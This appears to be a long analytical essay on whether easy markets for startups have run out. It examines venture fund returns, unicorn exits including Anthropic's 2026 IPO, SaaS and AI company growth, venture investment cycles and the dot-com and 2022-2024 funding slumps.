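Anthropic went public on November 19, selling shares at $83 each. It raised $81.3 billion, beating SpaceX's record of $75 billion (CBS News, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*). The shares closed their first day at just over $97 (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*), which valued the company at $1.3 trillion (Bhuiyan, 2026, *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation*).

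SpaceX fits the reply that companies are staying private longer, since it was about 24 years old when it listed. It also casts some doubt on Funk's judgment of particular technologies, because he had called its satellite internet service, Starlink, a niche with just over four million subscribers. But the listing doesn't show what investors think Starlink is worth, because they were also buying a rocket business and the AI company xAI, which SpaceX had acquired for $250 billion.

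Anthropic is a harder case for Funk. It was founded in 2021, the year his first essay appeared, and in less than six years it reached a value that puts it well inside the top 100. Only Yahoo reached the top 100 faster in his table. In March 2025 he wrote that Anthropic and several other AI startups were in worse shape than OpenAI, whose losses exceeded its revenue.

Funk has a better case on profits. *Anthropic Stock Sputters After Historic IPO* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue grew 12-fold in 2025, but its expenses were still far larger and it lost $42 billion, more than in 2024. Anthropic therefore fails Funk's test, as all but six of his 73 unicorns did in 2019.

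OpenAI has had more trouble. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in September that the company wouldn't rush to list (Estrada, *OpenAI's IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount*, 2026). By December it had moved the listing to the first half of 2027. It had also lowered the valuation at which it was seeking private money, from at least $1.4 trillion in September to $1.25 trillion, because investors had shown less interest than it expected (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues*, 2026).

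#### The unicorns still waiting

The typical unicorn has done nothing like this. NVCA counted 945 US unicorns on June 30, 2026, with a combined value of $5.3 trillion, about a third of which came from Anthropic and OpenAI. According to Stanford, nearly half of unicorns had been in investors' portfolios for at least nine years, and NVCA found that 41% had not raised money since at least 2022.

Few unicorns are going public or being acquired. Excluding SpaceX's listing and its purchase of xAI, US venture exits in the first half of 2026 were about $200 billion, or 4% of what the unicorns are supposedly worth. Emily Zheng, an analyst at PitchBook, told Garfinkle (2026), in *The cracks in venture are beginning to show*, that most of the year's listings were in health care and that the market for new listings remains closed to all but a few companies.

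Those that do exit often sell for less than their latest private valuation. EconoTimes' *Most Unicorn Exit Valuations Were Below Latest Private Financing Valuations* (2026) reports that 10 of the 15 unicorns that exited in the third quarter did so. The software company Airtable sold for $1.28 billion, 89% below its 2021 valuation of $11.7 billion.

So the winners do account for most of the total, and Funk's description of the ordinary unicorn has held up well. The listings may not raise the average return much either, because fund managers had already marked up their largest holdings. Industrial companies in the Cambridge Associates index, including at least one that went public in 2026 (presumably SpaceX), gained 77.2% as a group in 2025. The listings will largely turn existing paper gains into cash, and only for the funds that own the shares.

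This concentration makes fund returns a poor gauge of technological progress. If one company can be worth two thirds of a decade's exits, the decade's returns depend heavily on whether that company succeeds. A trend based on so few successes could easily be due to luck.

### More money for the same startups

Even a real fall in returns need not mean that opportunities are running out, because returns also depend on the price investors pay. If a startup will sell for $400 million in eight years, a fund that invests at a $20 million valuation gets back 20 times its money, ignoring later dilution. If several funds compete for the deal and push the valuation to $80 million, the winner gets back only five times its money from the same startup, with the same product and customers.

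In *Money Chasing Deals?* (2000), Paul Gompers and Josh Lerner found that venture funds paid higher valuations for startups when more money flowed into the funds. This held even after they adjusted for the level of the stock market. The higher valuations had no apparent connection with how well the startups did later, so the funds seemed to be competing for a limited number of attractive deals rather than paying more for better startups.

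Startup valuations have risen again. NVCA reports that the median valuation at Series A was 89.9% higher in the first half of 2026 than in 2021, a boom year. If the 2026 startups eventually sell for as much as those from 2021, their investors will get back a little over half as much per dollar invested. The median valuation at Series D and beyond also rose, from $850 million in 2025 to just over $2 billion.

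Investors can also lose money when a company's valuation falls relative to its revenue. In an example from Cambridge Associates, an investor buys into a company at 19 times its revenue and sells at 8 times. Revenue must grow to almost 2.4 times its original level for the investor to break even. At those multiples, a company could double its sales and still lose money for its investors.

Returns can also fall because, as funds invest more, a larger share of the money goes to weaker opportunities. Funk himself calls this the most straightforward reason for the decline. But it can happen even when the number of good opportunities is constant or growing, as long as the money grows faster. We therefore can't tell from a fall in returns alone whether the amount of money or the supply of good opportunities has changed.

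### Value that investors don't capture

Investors also receive only part of what a new technology is worth. In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), the economist William Nordhaus estimated that innovators captured about 2% of the value of their innovations in the US between 1948 and 2001. Consumers got most of the rest, largely through lower prices.

This estimate alone doesn't show that recent startups have created as much value as earlier ones. If innovators always kept the same 2%, a fall in profits would still imply a fall in total value. But that share can shrink when startups compete on price. When a dozen of them offer nearly the same food delivery service, for example, customers gain at the investors' expense. Uber had lost well over $30 billion in total by early 2024, and some of that money paid for cheap rides, a benefit to riders that Funk's emphasis on profit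 leaves out.

It also leaves out costs to other people, and this omission supports his argument. He cites a Wall Street Journal report that traffic in downtown San Francisco slowed by 21% between 2010 and 2016, as ride-hailing spread. Uber's accounts don't include the time other drivers lose behind its cars. A startup can therefore be worth more or less to society than to its investors, and we can't tell which from returns alone.

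### Whether high returns would show progress

Venture returns, whether high or low, are weak evidence about technological limits. The three best calendar years for venture funds through 2021 were 1999, 2020 and 2021, when investors paid unusually high prices for technology companies. People who bought at the peak in 1999 lost money, part of which had gone to the venture funds that sold to them. The internet kept spreading while the funds started in 1999, as a group, were failing to repay their investors.

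The latest high returns need similar caution. Funds of the 2023 vintage gained 50.5% in 2025, mainly because their technology companies rose in value by 80%. For now, those gains mostly measure what other investors will pay for a share in an AI company, though they may prove justified. High returns can also come from market power, since a startup that becomes a monopoly can raise its prices without improving its product.

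Comparing venture funds with listed shares is also a problem because listed companies develop new technology too. In the three years to March 2026, venture funds trailed their Nasdaq equivalent by more than ten percentage points a year, partly because rapid progress in AI made listed companies much more valuable. Funk points out that Nvidia and other large listed companies were the main beneficiaries of the AI boom.

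## Whether the easy markets for startups have run out

Low venture returns can come from a shortage of good opportunities or from too much money invested in the same ones. To test premise 2, that easy markets are running out, we have to look at how many customers are left to win, what it costs to reach them and who already serves them. The best-known essays making this case appeared between 2017 and 2024, before AI companies had earned most of their revenue, so we can also check their predictions.

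### Trying the definition on three markets

Web search in 1998 met only two of the three conditions for an easy market. Demand was large and growing fast, and Google needed little money by today's standards, but Yahoo and AltaVista were strong rivals. Google didn't have to take all its users from them, however, because most people who would search the web in 2005 were not yet online.

The growth of a market therefore matters as much as the strength of the companies in it. Suppose a startup wins half of all new spending in its market and none of the existing spending. If the market grows 50% a year, the startup has 40% of it after four years. At 20% a year it has 26%, and at 3% a year only 6%. To win more than that in the slowest market, it has to persuade customers to leave a company they already use.

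A mobile app in 2009 fits the definition much better. Apple's App Store had opened the year before, a few programmers could write an app, and most Americans had not yet bought a smartphone. In *Growth is getting hard from intensive competition, consolidation, and saturation* (2017), the investor Andrew Chen recalled that the first apps competed only with boredom, because people used them while waiting in line or commuting. By 2017 a new app had to draw users away from apps they already liked.

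Business software was a mixed case in 2019. Much of it was software as a service (SaaS), online software sold by subscription. It was cheap to write, but a startup with a good general-purpose product could expect a large company to copy it, as Microsoft did to Slack with Teams. *Unstoppable Growth* (2026), by the consultancy Winning by Design, counts more than 50,000 SaaS vendors at the industry's peak around 2021. Software for a single trade was less crowded. The payments company Stripe (2025) describes products made for pizzerias, towing companies and funeral homes, and reports that 60% of small US businesses use software of this kind. A founder selling to funeral homes was probably competing with paper and spreadsheets, but had a limited number of potential customers.

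The definition is much harder to apply in advance. Several investors turned Google down, for example. In his essay *Invisible asymptotes*, which draws on his time forecasting sales at Amazon, Wei writes that many startups and even large technology companies can't tell where their growth will level off. He advises them to find out why people choose not to buy, since a company that fixes the reason can raise that limit.

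### The rising cost of winning users

Chen argued that growth had slowed because the usual routes to new users had become crowded. Facebook had 2 million advertisers in 2015 and more than 5 million in 2017, while its user base was growing by 17% a year. If that rate held for both years, the number of advertisers per user rose by about 80%. Free routes were also closing. Facebook and Google owned most of the ten most popular mobile apps, and people had learned to ignore banner ads and invitations from friends to try a new service.

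But much of Chen's essay is about stronger competition, which is different from saturation. Cheap tools now let any startup see which users stayed and which left, which once required a team of engineers. Large companies have also become quicker to copy successful features. Both changes would make growth harder even in a market with plenty of unserved customers, so they support the explanation that premise 2 rejects, that the structure of the industry changed.

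Chen also expected new markets to replace the old ones. He described the difficulty as the end of a cycle in mobile and web software that began in 2007, and quoted the investor Elad Gil on the previous cycle. When the web boom ended in 2000 and 2001, investors funded mobile startups before the technology was ready. A few years later, mobile apps were about as easy a market as startups have ever had. The easy markets people knew of in 2002 were gone, but that was a poor guide to the following decade.

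### Ceilings on users and on time

Luttig wrote that when spending on SaaS grew 50% a year, new software companies could easily find customers because established companies couldn't react fast enough to serve them all. He thought that by 2020 the adoption of smartphones, the internet and business software was following logistic curves and levelling off. He expected new software companies in the 2020s to compete mainly with other internet companies instead of with pen and paper, and so to grow at those companies' expense.

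He was right about smartphones. According to Pew Research Center's *Americans’ Use of Mobile Devices in 2026* (2026), 91% of US adults own one, the same share as in 2024 and 2025. Ownership grew by about 18% a year from 2011 to 2015, 5% from 2015 to 2019 and 2% from 2019 to 2024, though Pew changed its survey method in 2023. Among adults under 50, 97% own one, so most of the remaining growth would have to come from older people.

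Internet use is also growing slowly, but it is further from its ceiling. ITU (2026), the United Nations agency for digital technology, estimates that 6.3 billion people, or 76% of the world, are online, up from 6.1 billion in 2025. Wang (2026), in *国际电信联盟：2026年全球网民约63亿*, reports from the same study that 93% of people in high-income countries use the internet, compared with 32% in low-income countries. Two billion people are still offline, which is a large unmet demand. But many are poor, so a startup that reached them would earn much less from each than Facebook earned from its early American users.

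Smith also argued in his 2024 essay for Noahpinion that time limits growth, because Americans' time online had levelled off at a little under seven hours a day and even a much better product couldn't add hours to the day. The limit may instead be how much time people want to spend online. A Pew Research Center survey (2026) found that just over half of US adults think they spend too much time on their smartphones, while only 3% think they spend too little. In the past year, 45% had tried to cut back.

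These are good reasons to doubt that another Facebook or Instagram will appear soon. But they don't cap revenue, because revenue per user can rise. Facebook's was rising quickly when Chen wrote, partly because so many advertisers were bidding. Smith's limit on time also matters less for software that works unattended. In a talk published as Stripe's *Inside the AI economy* (2026), Maia Josebachvili, who runs Stripe's AI business, describes an engineer who gives work to AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) before going to bed and finds code ready for review in the morning. The engineer's employer pays for this work, which takes up none of the engineer's evening.

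### How older software companies fared

Older software companies have slowed down, as Luttig and Smith expected. Tunguz, a venture investor, reports that listed SaaS companies' growth has fallen from 36% to 17% since 2023, and that the fastest-growing quarter of them now grow more slowly than the slowest quarter did in 2016. He attributes this to the shortage of stock-market listings. Young, fast-growing companies have stayed private, so the listed group has aged, and its growth rate is no longer a good measure of growth in software as a whole.

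Customers also kept spending. SaaStr, a site for founders of software companies, put growth in SaaS and cloud spending at 20% in a year when growth at many traditional vendors had slowed to the teens or lower. According to Luttig, markets growing at about that rate had left room for startups. The figure includes cloud computing, which AI companies buy in large amounts, so demand for ordinary business software probably grew more slowly. Still, customers seem to have been shifting their spending to different products.

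Software shares then fell sharply in 2026. Morse reports in *SaaS is Dead. Long Live SaaS!* that they had lost 20% by mid-May and, for the first time, traded at a lower valuation multiple than the average S&P 500 company. The reasons he gives are almost the opposite of Luttig and Smith's, even though the fall itself seems to support them. Luttig worried that newcomers would have too little room, but Morse writes that investors thought AI had made software ten times cheaper to produce, which would bring in a wave of new startups and let customers build their own software.

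Smith's prediction about capital has held up best. He pointed out that Amazon raised only $8 million before its stock-market listing and was worth $1.75 trillion by 2024, and he doubted that AI companies could ever start so cheaply. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had committed to about $895 billion of future spending by the autumn of 2026, mostly on computing and infrastructure. The company also raised $65 billion from investors in a single quarter. Amazon was valued at $60 million when it raised its $8 million, so its value had grown about 29,000-fold by 2024. Anthropic's investors may do very well, but they will not match that growth, because it would make their $65 billion worth about fifteen times what the whole world produces in a year.

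Smith was also unsure whether AI companies would have much market power, because rivals might match their models at a fraction of the cost. So far the evidence is mixed. Tunguz notes in *Open Models Tack Toward the Frontier* that downloadable models keep catching up with the best private ones but have never held a substantial lead. Nolan reports that price cuts and discounts took about $600 million off Anthropic's revenue growth between the second and third quarters of 2026. Its revenue still rose by $5.4 billion, so the effect of price competition was small compared with the growth in use.

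Some of Luttig's lesser predictions also came at least partly true. He expected lenders to offer startups debt based on live operating data. Stripe now makes loans that small businesses repay as a percentage of their sales, though many of the borrowers are tradespeople, not Silicon Valley startups. Luttig also expected venture investors to go back to funding a vision before there were numbers to support it, and Tunguz writes that some founders now raise $100 million on an idea.

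### The growth of AI companies

Anthropic's revenue rose from $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, which is evidence that startups had not run out of large unmet demands. Demand for AI is not limited to one company. DataReportal's *Digital Around the World* (2026) reports 3.24 billion monthly users of generative AI, up 57% from a year earlier, although someone who uses two chatbots may be counted twice.

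Anthropic's revenue grew 144% in the second quarter and 47% in the third, and the increase was smaller in dollars too. This slowdown is weak evidence of market saturation, the bend in a logistic curve, because the company was also buying computing power at short notice, at significantly higher prices than under its long-term contracts. It would have had little reason to do so if it were running out of customers. If growth continued at 47% a quarter, revenue would still more than quadruple in a year.

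Luttig can fairly reply that he was writing about internet companies. He wrote that "harder problems" would be left after the internet's growth subsided, and he wanted venture money to go into research. He suggested that a future founder might be a scientist who had escaped academia, which fits Anthropic rather well. But he was wrong to expect sales and marketing to drive startups' growth in the 2020s. Anthropic's biggest constraint has been computing power, and Tunguz estimates that it spends 2.3 times as much on computing as on payroll, compared with 0.4 times at leading software companies.

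#### Stripe's comparison with earlier startups

A single company can be an exception, so showing that AI startups in general grow faster than earlier ones requires data on many companies. Stripe's data are more reliable than founders' announcements because Stripe processes the payments. Their coverage is also wide, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that 88% of the companies on the Forbes AI 50, a list of leading private AI companies, build on Stripe's platform. However, Stripe sells services to startups, so it benefits when starting a company looks attractive.

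Stripe compared the 100 AI companies with the most revenue on its platform in 2024 with the top 100 SaaS companies of 2018. It measured how long each company took to reach a given annualized revenue, which is roughly the latest month's revenue times twelve. The result for $1 million is from Indie Hackers, a site for independent founders, and the result for $5 million is from Stripe's letter. The table also includes figures from Carey's *Stripe Atlas startups in 2025*, which covers companies that used Stripe's incorporation service, and from Josebachvili's talk at Stripe.

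| Measure | Earlier group | Later group |
|---|---|---|
| Median time to $1 million annualized revenue | 15 months (SaaS, 2018) | 11 months (AI, 2024) |
| Median time to $5 million annualized revenue | 37 months (SaaS, 2018) | 24 months (AI, 2024) |
| Countries sold to in the first year, fastest-growing companies | 25 (SaaS, a few years ago) | 42 (AI, 2025) |
| Atlas startups that charge a customer within 30 days | 8% (2020) | 20% (2025) |
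| Atlas startups that raise money within 3 months | 3.1% (2024) | 2.2% (2025) |

The gap widens at higher revenues. According to the venture firm Wing, which summarized a Financial Times report on the same data, the AI companies grew from $1 million to $30 million five times as fast as the SaaS companies.

I would be cautious about the comparison of the top 100s, though.

An AI company that made its first sale in early 2023 had only about eighteen months to get into the 2024 group. One that needed three years to reach $5 million would be missing from the sample, whereas a slow but successful SaaS company had plenty of time to qualify by 2018. Stripe also had many more customers in 2024, so the top 100 came from a larger pool. And 2018 was well into the SaaS era, which Winning by Design dates from about 2010. The comparison is therefore weak evidence on whether AI is an easier market than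 SaaS was at the start.

The Atlas figures avoid most of these problems because they cover ordinary startups as well as successful ones. About 23,000 companies incorporated through the service in 2025. Carey reports that the median startup's revenue in its first six months was 39% higher than in the 2024 group. Revenue was 18% higher at the 10th percentile and 52% higher at the 90th, so the strongest startups gained most, but weak ones gained too. Early payments rose partly because, since January 2025, Atlas has let founders accept money before they receive a tax number. That change wouldn't by itself raise median revenue by 39%.

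These startups grew faster even though a smaller share of them had raised money, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that startups must now spend heavily to grow. But only 42% of Atlas founders said they were building AI companies, and Carey doesn't report their revenue separately. The figures also show how quickly customers arrive but not how long they stay, and a startup that wins customers in a month could lose them just as fast to a newer startup.

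### Whether AI has opened easy markets

Demand for leading AI models is enormous, but building one is not an easy market to enter, because a newcomer needs billions of dollars and has to compete with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The market's growth is good evidence that demand has not run out. It does not show where investors could again make huge returns on small sums, which was Smith's question.

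Startups that build products on top of existing models need far less capital. Lovable, which lets people create software by describing it, reported $100 million in revenue after eight months and $400 million eight months after that, according to Josebachvili. But competitors can start cheaply too. Axios' *AI startup founders are in flux* (2026) describes the barrier to launching an AI company as relatively low. The investor Lonsdale adds that it is hard for startups to compete in basic software infrastructure, such as the tools that connect a model to other programs, because the model makers can supply it themselves.

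Lonsdale sees more room in products that do the work of service businesses, such as the agencies that handle billing for doctors. This is probably the best candidate for a new easy market. The demand already exists, a startup can rent the AI model it needs, and a billing agency is a less formidable rival than Microsoft. The main competition may come from other startups with the same idea.

AI also makes some very small markets worth serving. In *The Mom-and-Pop SaaS era has arrived*, Verna (2026) expects people who know a trade well to build software for it themselves. If 5,000 piano tuners each paid $300 a year for a scheduling program, it would bring in $1.5 million a year. That is a very good income for two founders who need no investors, but too little to interest a venture fund that hopes to find the next Google. The number of markets like this could grow without giving venture funds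 anything to invest in.

### New demand or displaced spending

Luttig's claim that one company's revenue is another's loss could still be true of AI. If a business replaces its customer-service software with a startup's AI product, the startup grows at the older vendor's expense. If it pays for AI instead of a billing agency, the software industry gains a customer, but the agency loses one. Demand is entirely new only when someone buys something they would otherwise have gone without, such as a custom program for a shop that could never afford a programmer.

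AI companies can't have taken most of their revenue from the existing sales of software companies, because those sales were still growing. They may have taken some of the growth that older vendors would otherwise have had. Consumer spending suggests that at least part of the demand is new. The number of customers buying AI products through Link, Stripe's service for storing payment details, rose from just under 6 million one year to more than 14 million the next. Its top buyers' monthly spending on AI rose from $140 to $371, too large an increase to have come just from cancelling a streaming service. Stripe says $371 is more than the average American spends each month on internet, streaming and phone service combined. But many of these buyers probably use AI for work, and some of what they buy may replace a freelancer.

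Adding up the revenue of AI companies also overstates how much customers spend. When a programmer pays for the coding assistant Cursor, Cursor passes some of the money to the companies whose models it uses, and Cursor and those companies all count that share as revenue.

Premise 2 depends less on whether AI revenue is new to the economy than on whether it is new to startups. Businesses spend far more on wages than on software, so a startup that can sell finished work has a much larger market than one that sells tools to the people doing it. Founders would count this demand as a market that was closed to them a few years ago, though workers who lose their jobs may not see it as new or welcome.

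### What "exhausted" can mean

Premise 2 is strongest for consumer internet services in rich countries and general-purpose office software. Nearly everyone in these markets already has a smartphone, an internet connection and a favorite app, so a new company has to win people over from a capable rival. Luttig and Smith described these markets accurately, and AI has made business harder for many of the companies in them.

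The argument is also about one kind of company, the startup that needs little money and could become enormous. Smith explains why venture funds do worse when such startups are scarce. A fund that could back 100 internet startups might afford only 10 that build hardware. If each has a 1% chance of becoming a giant, the fund's chance of owning at least one falls from 63% to about 10%. The fund's odds can therefore worsen even if there are as many good ideas as before.

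Premise 2 wrongly treats these markets as the only ones. Smith wrote in 2024 that he wasn't sure any technology on the horizon could replace the large profits investors had made from the internet. Two years later, AI had clearly replaced the growth, but it was still unclear whether it would offer investments as cheap as the internet had.

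## Cycles of investment as the cause of a slowdown

Startups can slow down because they run short of customers or investors. When investors pull back, fewer founders can raise money, and companies that already have some must grow more slowly to make it last. From outside, this slowdown looks much like saturation, but it ends when investors return.

### How a venture cycle works

A cycle usually begins when the share prices of listed technology companies rise. Startups can then go public at high valuations or sell themselves to companies whose shares have gone up. As a result, venture funds return a lot of cash to their limited partners, who commit more to the next funds.

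Some of the extra money comes from investors who keep a fixed share of their portfolio in venture, whatever they think of startups. Suppose a university endowment has $900 million in listed shares and $100 million in venture funds, and its policy is to keep 10% in venture. If the shares rise by 30% before the venture funds update their valuations, the endowment is worth $1.27 billion and needs to put another $27 million into venture. If the shares fall by 30% instead, it has $27 million too much in venture and stops making new commitments.

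After a rise, the funds have much more money to invest but not many more experienced people to invest it. According to strategy+business' *Lessons of the Last Bubble*, venture firms in the late 1990s received more proposals than they could check properly, so they began to judge startups by whether other firms were investing in similar ones. Weaker startups therefore raised money, often several with the same idea.

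After a few years, many venture-funded startups miss their forecasts. Share prices fall and very few companies go public, so venture funds can't sell even their good companies. The funds save their remaining cash for startups they already own, and new founders struggle to raise money until prices recover. This can all happen without any change in technology or in the number of customers.

The best evidence on the start of the cycle is *Venture Capital Investment Cycles* (2008), by Paul Gompers, Anna Kovner, Josh Lerner and David Scharfstein, which compares venture investment in each industry with signals from the stock market, such as how many companies from that industry had recently listed. When the signals improved, investment rose, especially among the venture firms with the most experience in that industry. This suggests that booms are not simply the result of naive newcomers getting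 carried away. The extra investments were also about as successful as the usual ones. Part of a boom therefore seems to be a sensible response to better opportunities, so the retreat afterwards could also reflect worse ones.

### Riskier startups or worse ones

A high failure rate after a boom can mean that investors were trying riskier ideas, though it is often taken as proof that they had run out of good ones. Suppose an ordinary startup has a 20% chance of being worth $100 million. A worse startup might have a 10% chance of the same outcome, and a riskier one a 10% chance of being worth $200 million. The worse and riskier startups fail equally often, but the riskier one has the same expected value as the ordinary one.

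To find out what kind of startups investors fund in booms, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2013), in *Investment cycles and startup innovation*, tracked 12,285 US startups until the end of 2010. Each had raised its first early-stage round between 1985 and 2004. They measured how busy the market was by counting the other startups that raised a first round in the same quarter. A startup's chance of bankruptcy rose from 20% if it was funded in a quiet quarter (the 25th percentile) to 35% if it was funded in a busy one (the 75th). Yet among startups that went public, those funded in busy quarters were worth about $54 million more when they listed (the sample median was $151 million). They also had more patents, which other inventors cited more often. The pattern held when the most extreme quarters of the internet bubble were excluded.

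The same venture firms changed what they funded as the market heated up, and the more experienced ones seem to have taken more risk. More of their investments failed, but their successes were bigger. Less experienced firms also had more failures, but without bigger successes.

Inventors might have riskier ideas to offer in busy quarters. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf tried to isolate the effect of money by looking at buyout funds, which buy established companies and seldom back new inventions. Pension funds and endowments tend to decide on buyout and venture funds together, so venture firms also receive more money when buyout fundraising is strong. Venture firms funded riskier startups when buyout funds had raised a lot five to eight quarters earlier, and the effect was stronger than in the simple comparison. The method assumes that buyout fundraising has no other connection with the risks venture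 firms later take. A long period of general optimism could make that assumption false, but the result is still better evidence than a correlation alone.

Lerner's *Boom and Bust in the Venture Capital Industry* is less favorable to booms, arguing that venture capital can become much less effective at producing innovation when investors overfund a sector. The two views are compatible if booms fund both redundant startups, such as a tenth online pet shop, and a few strange proposals that turn out to be important. For premise 2, this means that a wave of bankruptcies is weak evidence about whether good opportunities remain. The size of the successes is better evidence, but it takes years to become clear.

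### What investors stop funding in a recession

If investment booms fund bolder startups, such startups should get less funding in slumps. Howell, Lerner and colleagues (2020) tested this in *How Resilient is Venture-Backed Innovation?* using 2.68 million US patents issued between 1976 and 2017. In normal times, a patent from a venture-backed company was about 2.5 times as likely as other patents to be among the 1% most cited. In recessions, it was only about twice as likely. Early-stage companies accounted for the entire decline.

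Deals followed the same pattern. Early-stage deals fell by about 30% in recessions, while late-stage deals hardly changed.

A recession reduces demand as well as funding, so the drop could reflect a lack of opportunities. Howell and colleagues give several reasons to think that funding mattered a great deal. Startups that had raised a round in the six months before a recession, and so had cash to spend, produced patents of the same quality as before. Companies that patented in both good times and bad were no less inventive in the bad times, which suggests that investors were choosing different companies. Most industries also kept their usual share of deals, whereas a fall in demand would probably have hurt startups selling consumer goods much more than biotechnology startups, whose drugs are many years from sale.

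Howell and colleagues conclude that in recessions, venture firms try to conserve cash and move toward less innovative companies that are closer to making a profit. A slump can therefore temporarily reduce the number of important inventions from startups, even if just as many remain to be made. Someone who looked only at the patents might think that technology was approaching its limits.

These findings come from only five recessions, though the fall in early-stage deals doesn't depend on any one of them. They also may not apply to every venture slump, since the one that began in 2022 happened without a US recession.

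### Perez's theory of technological revolutions

The economist Carlota Perez argues that a crash is a normal stage in the spread of a major technology. In *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital* (2002), she describes five revolutions since the 1770s: early factories and canals, steam and railways, steel and electricity, oil and mass production, and information technology.

Each cycle begins with an installation period of roughly twenty to thirty years. Investors put large sums into the new technology and build far more of it than customers will yet pay for, and the period ends in a mania, such as Britain's railway mania of the 1840s. The crash that follows ruins many investors, but the railways or cables remain, and new owners can buy them cheaply. In the deployment period that follows, established companies put the technology to use throughout the economy, and governments write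 rules to suit it. The most widespread gains come in this second period.

On this theory, a fall in startup funding could mean that investors are leaving just as the technology is about to have its greatest effect, which is almost the opposite of the saturation argument's conclusion.

The main objection to Perez's theory is that it rests on only five cases, and she decides where each one begins and ends, often loosely. Her turning points between installation and deployment last from about two years in the 1840s to fourteen in the United States after 1929. She first placed the latest one at the crash of 2000, but after the financial crisis of 2008 she treated the two crashes as parts of a single turning point. When the golden age she expected still didn't arrive, she blamed governments for failing to steer the economy toward it. She may be right, but it is hard to see what evidence could count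 against a theory that can be adjusted this much.

The same problem makes Perez's account a poor guide to 2026. She has argued that AI belongs to the information technology revolution, in which case the crash has already happened and AI is part of the deployment period. If AI is instead a sixth revolution, we are in its installation period and should expect a crash. Her account is more useful for showing that a technology can spread during a financial collapse, as happened after 2000.

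### The dot-com bust

The dot-com bust is a hard test for the idea that a drop in startup funding indicates technological limits, because the fall was so large. US venture investment dropped from about $105 billion in 2000 to about $20 billion in 2003, according to NVCA figures published at the time. The Nasdaq index lost 77% of its value between March 2000 and September 2002.

Internet startups suffered most. *Was there too little entry during the Dot Com Era?* (Goldfarb, Kirsch and Miller, 2006) reports that investors committed $15.1 billion to internet-related venture funds in the last quarter of 1999 and only $283 million in the third quarter of 2001. Stock-market listings of internet companies fell from 44 in one quarter of 1999 to none at the end of 2000. Venture firms funded about 50 internet companies a quarter until mid-1998 and 490 in the first quarter of 2000, but the number was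 back at its 1998 level by mid-2002.

#### How many companies died

When *strategy+business* writers asked people what share of dot-coms had failed, most guessed about 90%. Goldfarb and colleagues found a much lower failure rate among companies that had sought money from one venture fund between 1998 and 2002. They used the companies' archived business plans to identify 788 internet businesses that had built a website and had something to sell. In 2004, 48% of these businesses were still operating, including those that had continued under a new owner.

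On average, about 14% of the companies closed each year. At that rate, 47% of a group would be left after five years, so the two results are consistent. The yearly rate reached 19% only in 2004. For comparison, an average of 15% of American car makers left the industry each year between 1900 and 1909, and 30% of tire makers left in the worst year of their shakeout.

However, survival is weak evidence of success, because keeping a website running costs much less than keeping a car factory open. Only 16% of the surviving companies had a site among the 100,000 most visited. Survival also doesn't mean that investors did well. Goldfarb and colleagues looked at 138 companies in the sample that had each raised at least $3 million. Those that had closed or been sold by the time of the study had lost their investors an average of 44.5% a year.

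Luo and Mann (2011), in *Survival and growth of Silicon Valley high-tech businesses born in 2000*, found that these firms had a below-average survival rate over the following nine years. Datamation reported that 22% of the 1,842 companies that raised their first venture money in 1999 had gone out of business, compared with an average of 15% for those from the previous seven years. The older companies had had longer to fail, so these figures understate the gap. This is what one would expect from Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf's results. But closures fell fairly soon. Datamation also reported that 93 online companies shut down or went bankrupt in the first half of 2002, down from 345 in the first half of 2001.

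#### Why investors left all at once

Goldfarb and colleagues blame much of the damage on the idea of "Get Big Fast". Investors believed that the first company to become large in each online market would keep out its rivals, so they gave a few companies huge sums and told them to worry about profits later. The online grocer Webvan lost $35.1 million on revenue of $395,000 in the first half of 1999. It then signed a $1 billion contract for 26 automated distribution centers, each with the capacity of about 18 supermarkets. It built three, never used their full capacity, and filed for bankruptcy in 2001.

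FreshDirect later sold groceries online in New York from a single distribution center. By 2006 it served 250,000 customers and, according to *Forbes*, had become profitable. Demand already existed in 1999, but it was much too small for Webvan's plan.

Goldfarb and colleagues suggest that after Get Big Fast failed, investors withdrew from all venture firms because they couldn't tell which ones had learned from the failure. They could have moved their money to smaller, more patient companies instead. Goldfarb and colleagues also argue that there had been too few internet startups, because founders stayed out of markets where a well-funded company had arrived first. Their survival figures are consistent with this but don't establish it, since cheap websites would also survive for a long time in a crowded market.

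#### What happened to the internet

The bust did some harm to the internet itself. A Pew Research Center survey (2001) found that when people lost a favorite site or had to start paying for it, roughly a third gave up looking for that service online. Newcomers were the most likely to give up. The number of websites was still growing, but much more slowly than in the late 1990s.

Venture investment fell by about 80% from 2000 to 2003, but the share of American adults who used the internet rose from about 52% to 61%, according to Pew's later surveys, and the share with broadband at home rose from about 3% to 16%. Online retail sales roughly doubled over the same period.

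US productivity also did well, with output per hour growing by about 3% a year between 2000 and 2004, somewhat faster than during the boom of the late 1990s. Some of this growth came from companies laying off workers in a weak economy, and some from computers and software they had bought before the crash. After 2005 productivity growth fell by about half, which could support the view that information technology had passed its peak. But venture funding was rising by then, so it was a misleading indicator of productivity growth in both periods.

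### The slump of 2022 to 2024

The next big slump had a more obvious trigger in rising interest rates. The US Federal Reserve raised its rate from near zero in March 2022 to more than 5% by July 2023. Higher rates reduce what investors will pay for profits that are many years away, and most of a startup's value comes from such profits. They also let pension funds earn a decent return from government bonds. The Nasdaq fell by about a third in 2022, new listings almost stopped, and US venture deal value fell by more than half between 2021 and 2023.

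The fall was also much too fast for saturation to be the main cause. Saturation is gradual, and US smartphone ownership grew by about 2% a year both before and after funding peaked. The number of available customers did not change enough in those two years to explain such a large drop.

The slump hit large rounds hardest. The average deal shrank from about $18 million to $11 million, while the number of companies raising their first venture round fell by only 18%. In the recessions that Howell and colleagues studied, early-stage startups suffered most and late-stage ones were fairly safe. This slump probably differed because hedge funds and other investors from outside the venture industry had paid for many of the giant rounds of 2021 and left when share prices fell.

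Interest rates explain the recovery less well. Deal value rose by 30% in 2024, although the Federal Reserve didn't start cutting rates until September, and AI companies received most of the new money. The Federal Reserve (2026) then voted 12–0 to raise rates on September 16, 2026, during the AI boom. *The Fed just delivered a unanimous rate hike* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that this was the first increase in three years and that no cuts were expected through 2027. Low interest rates can't fully explain the boom, because it reached record size without them.

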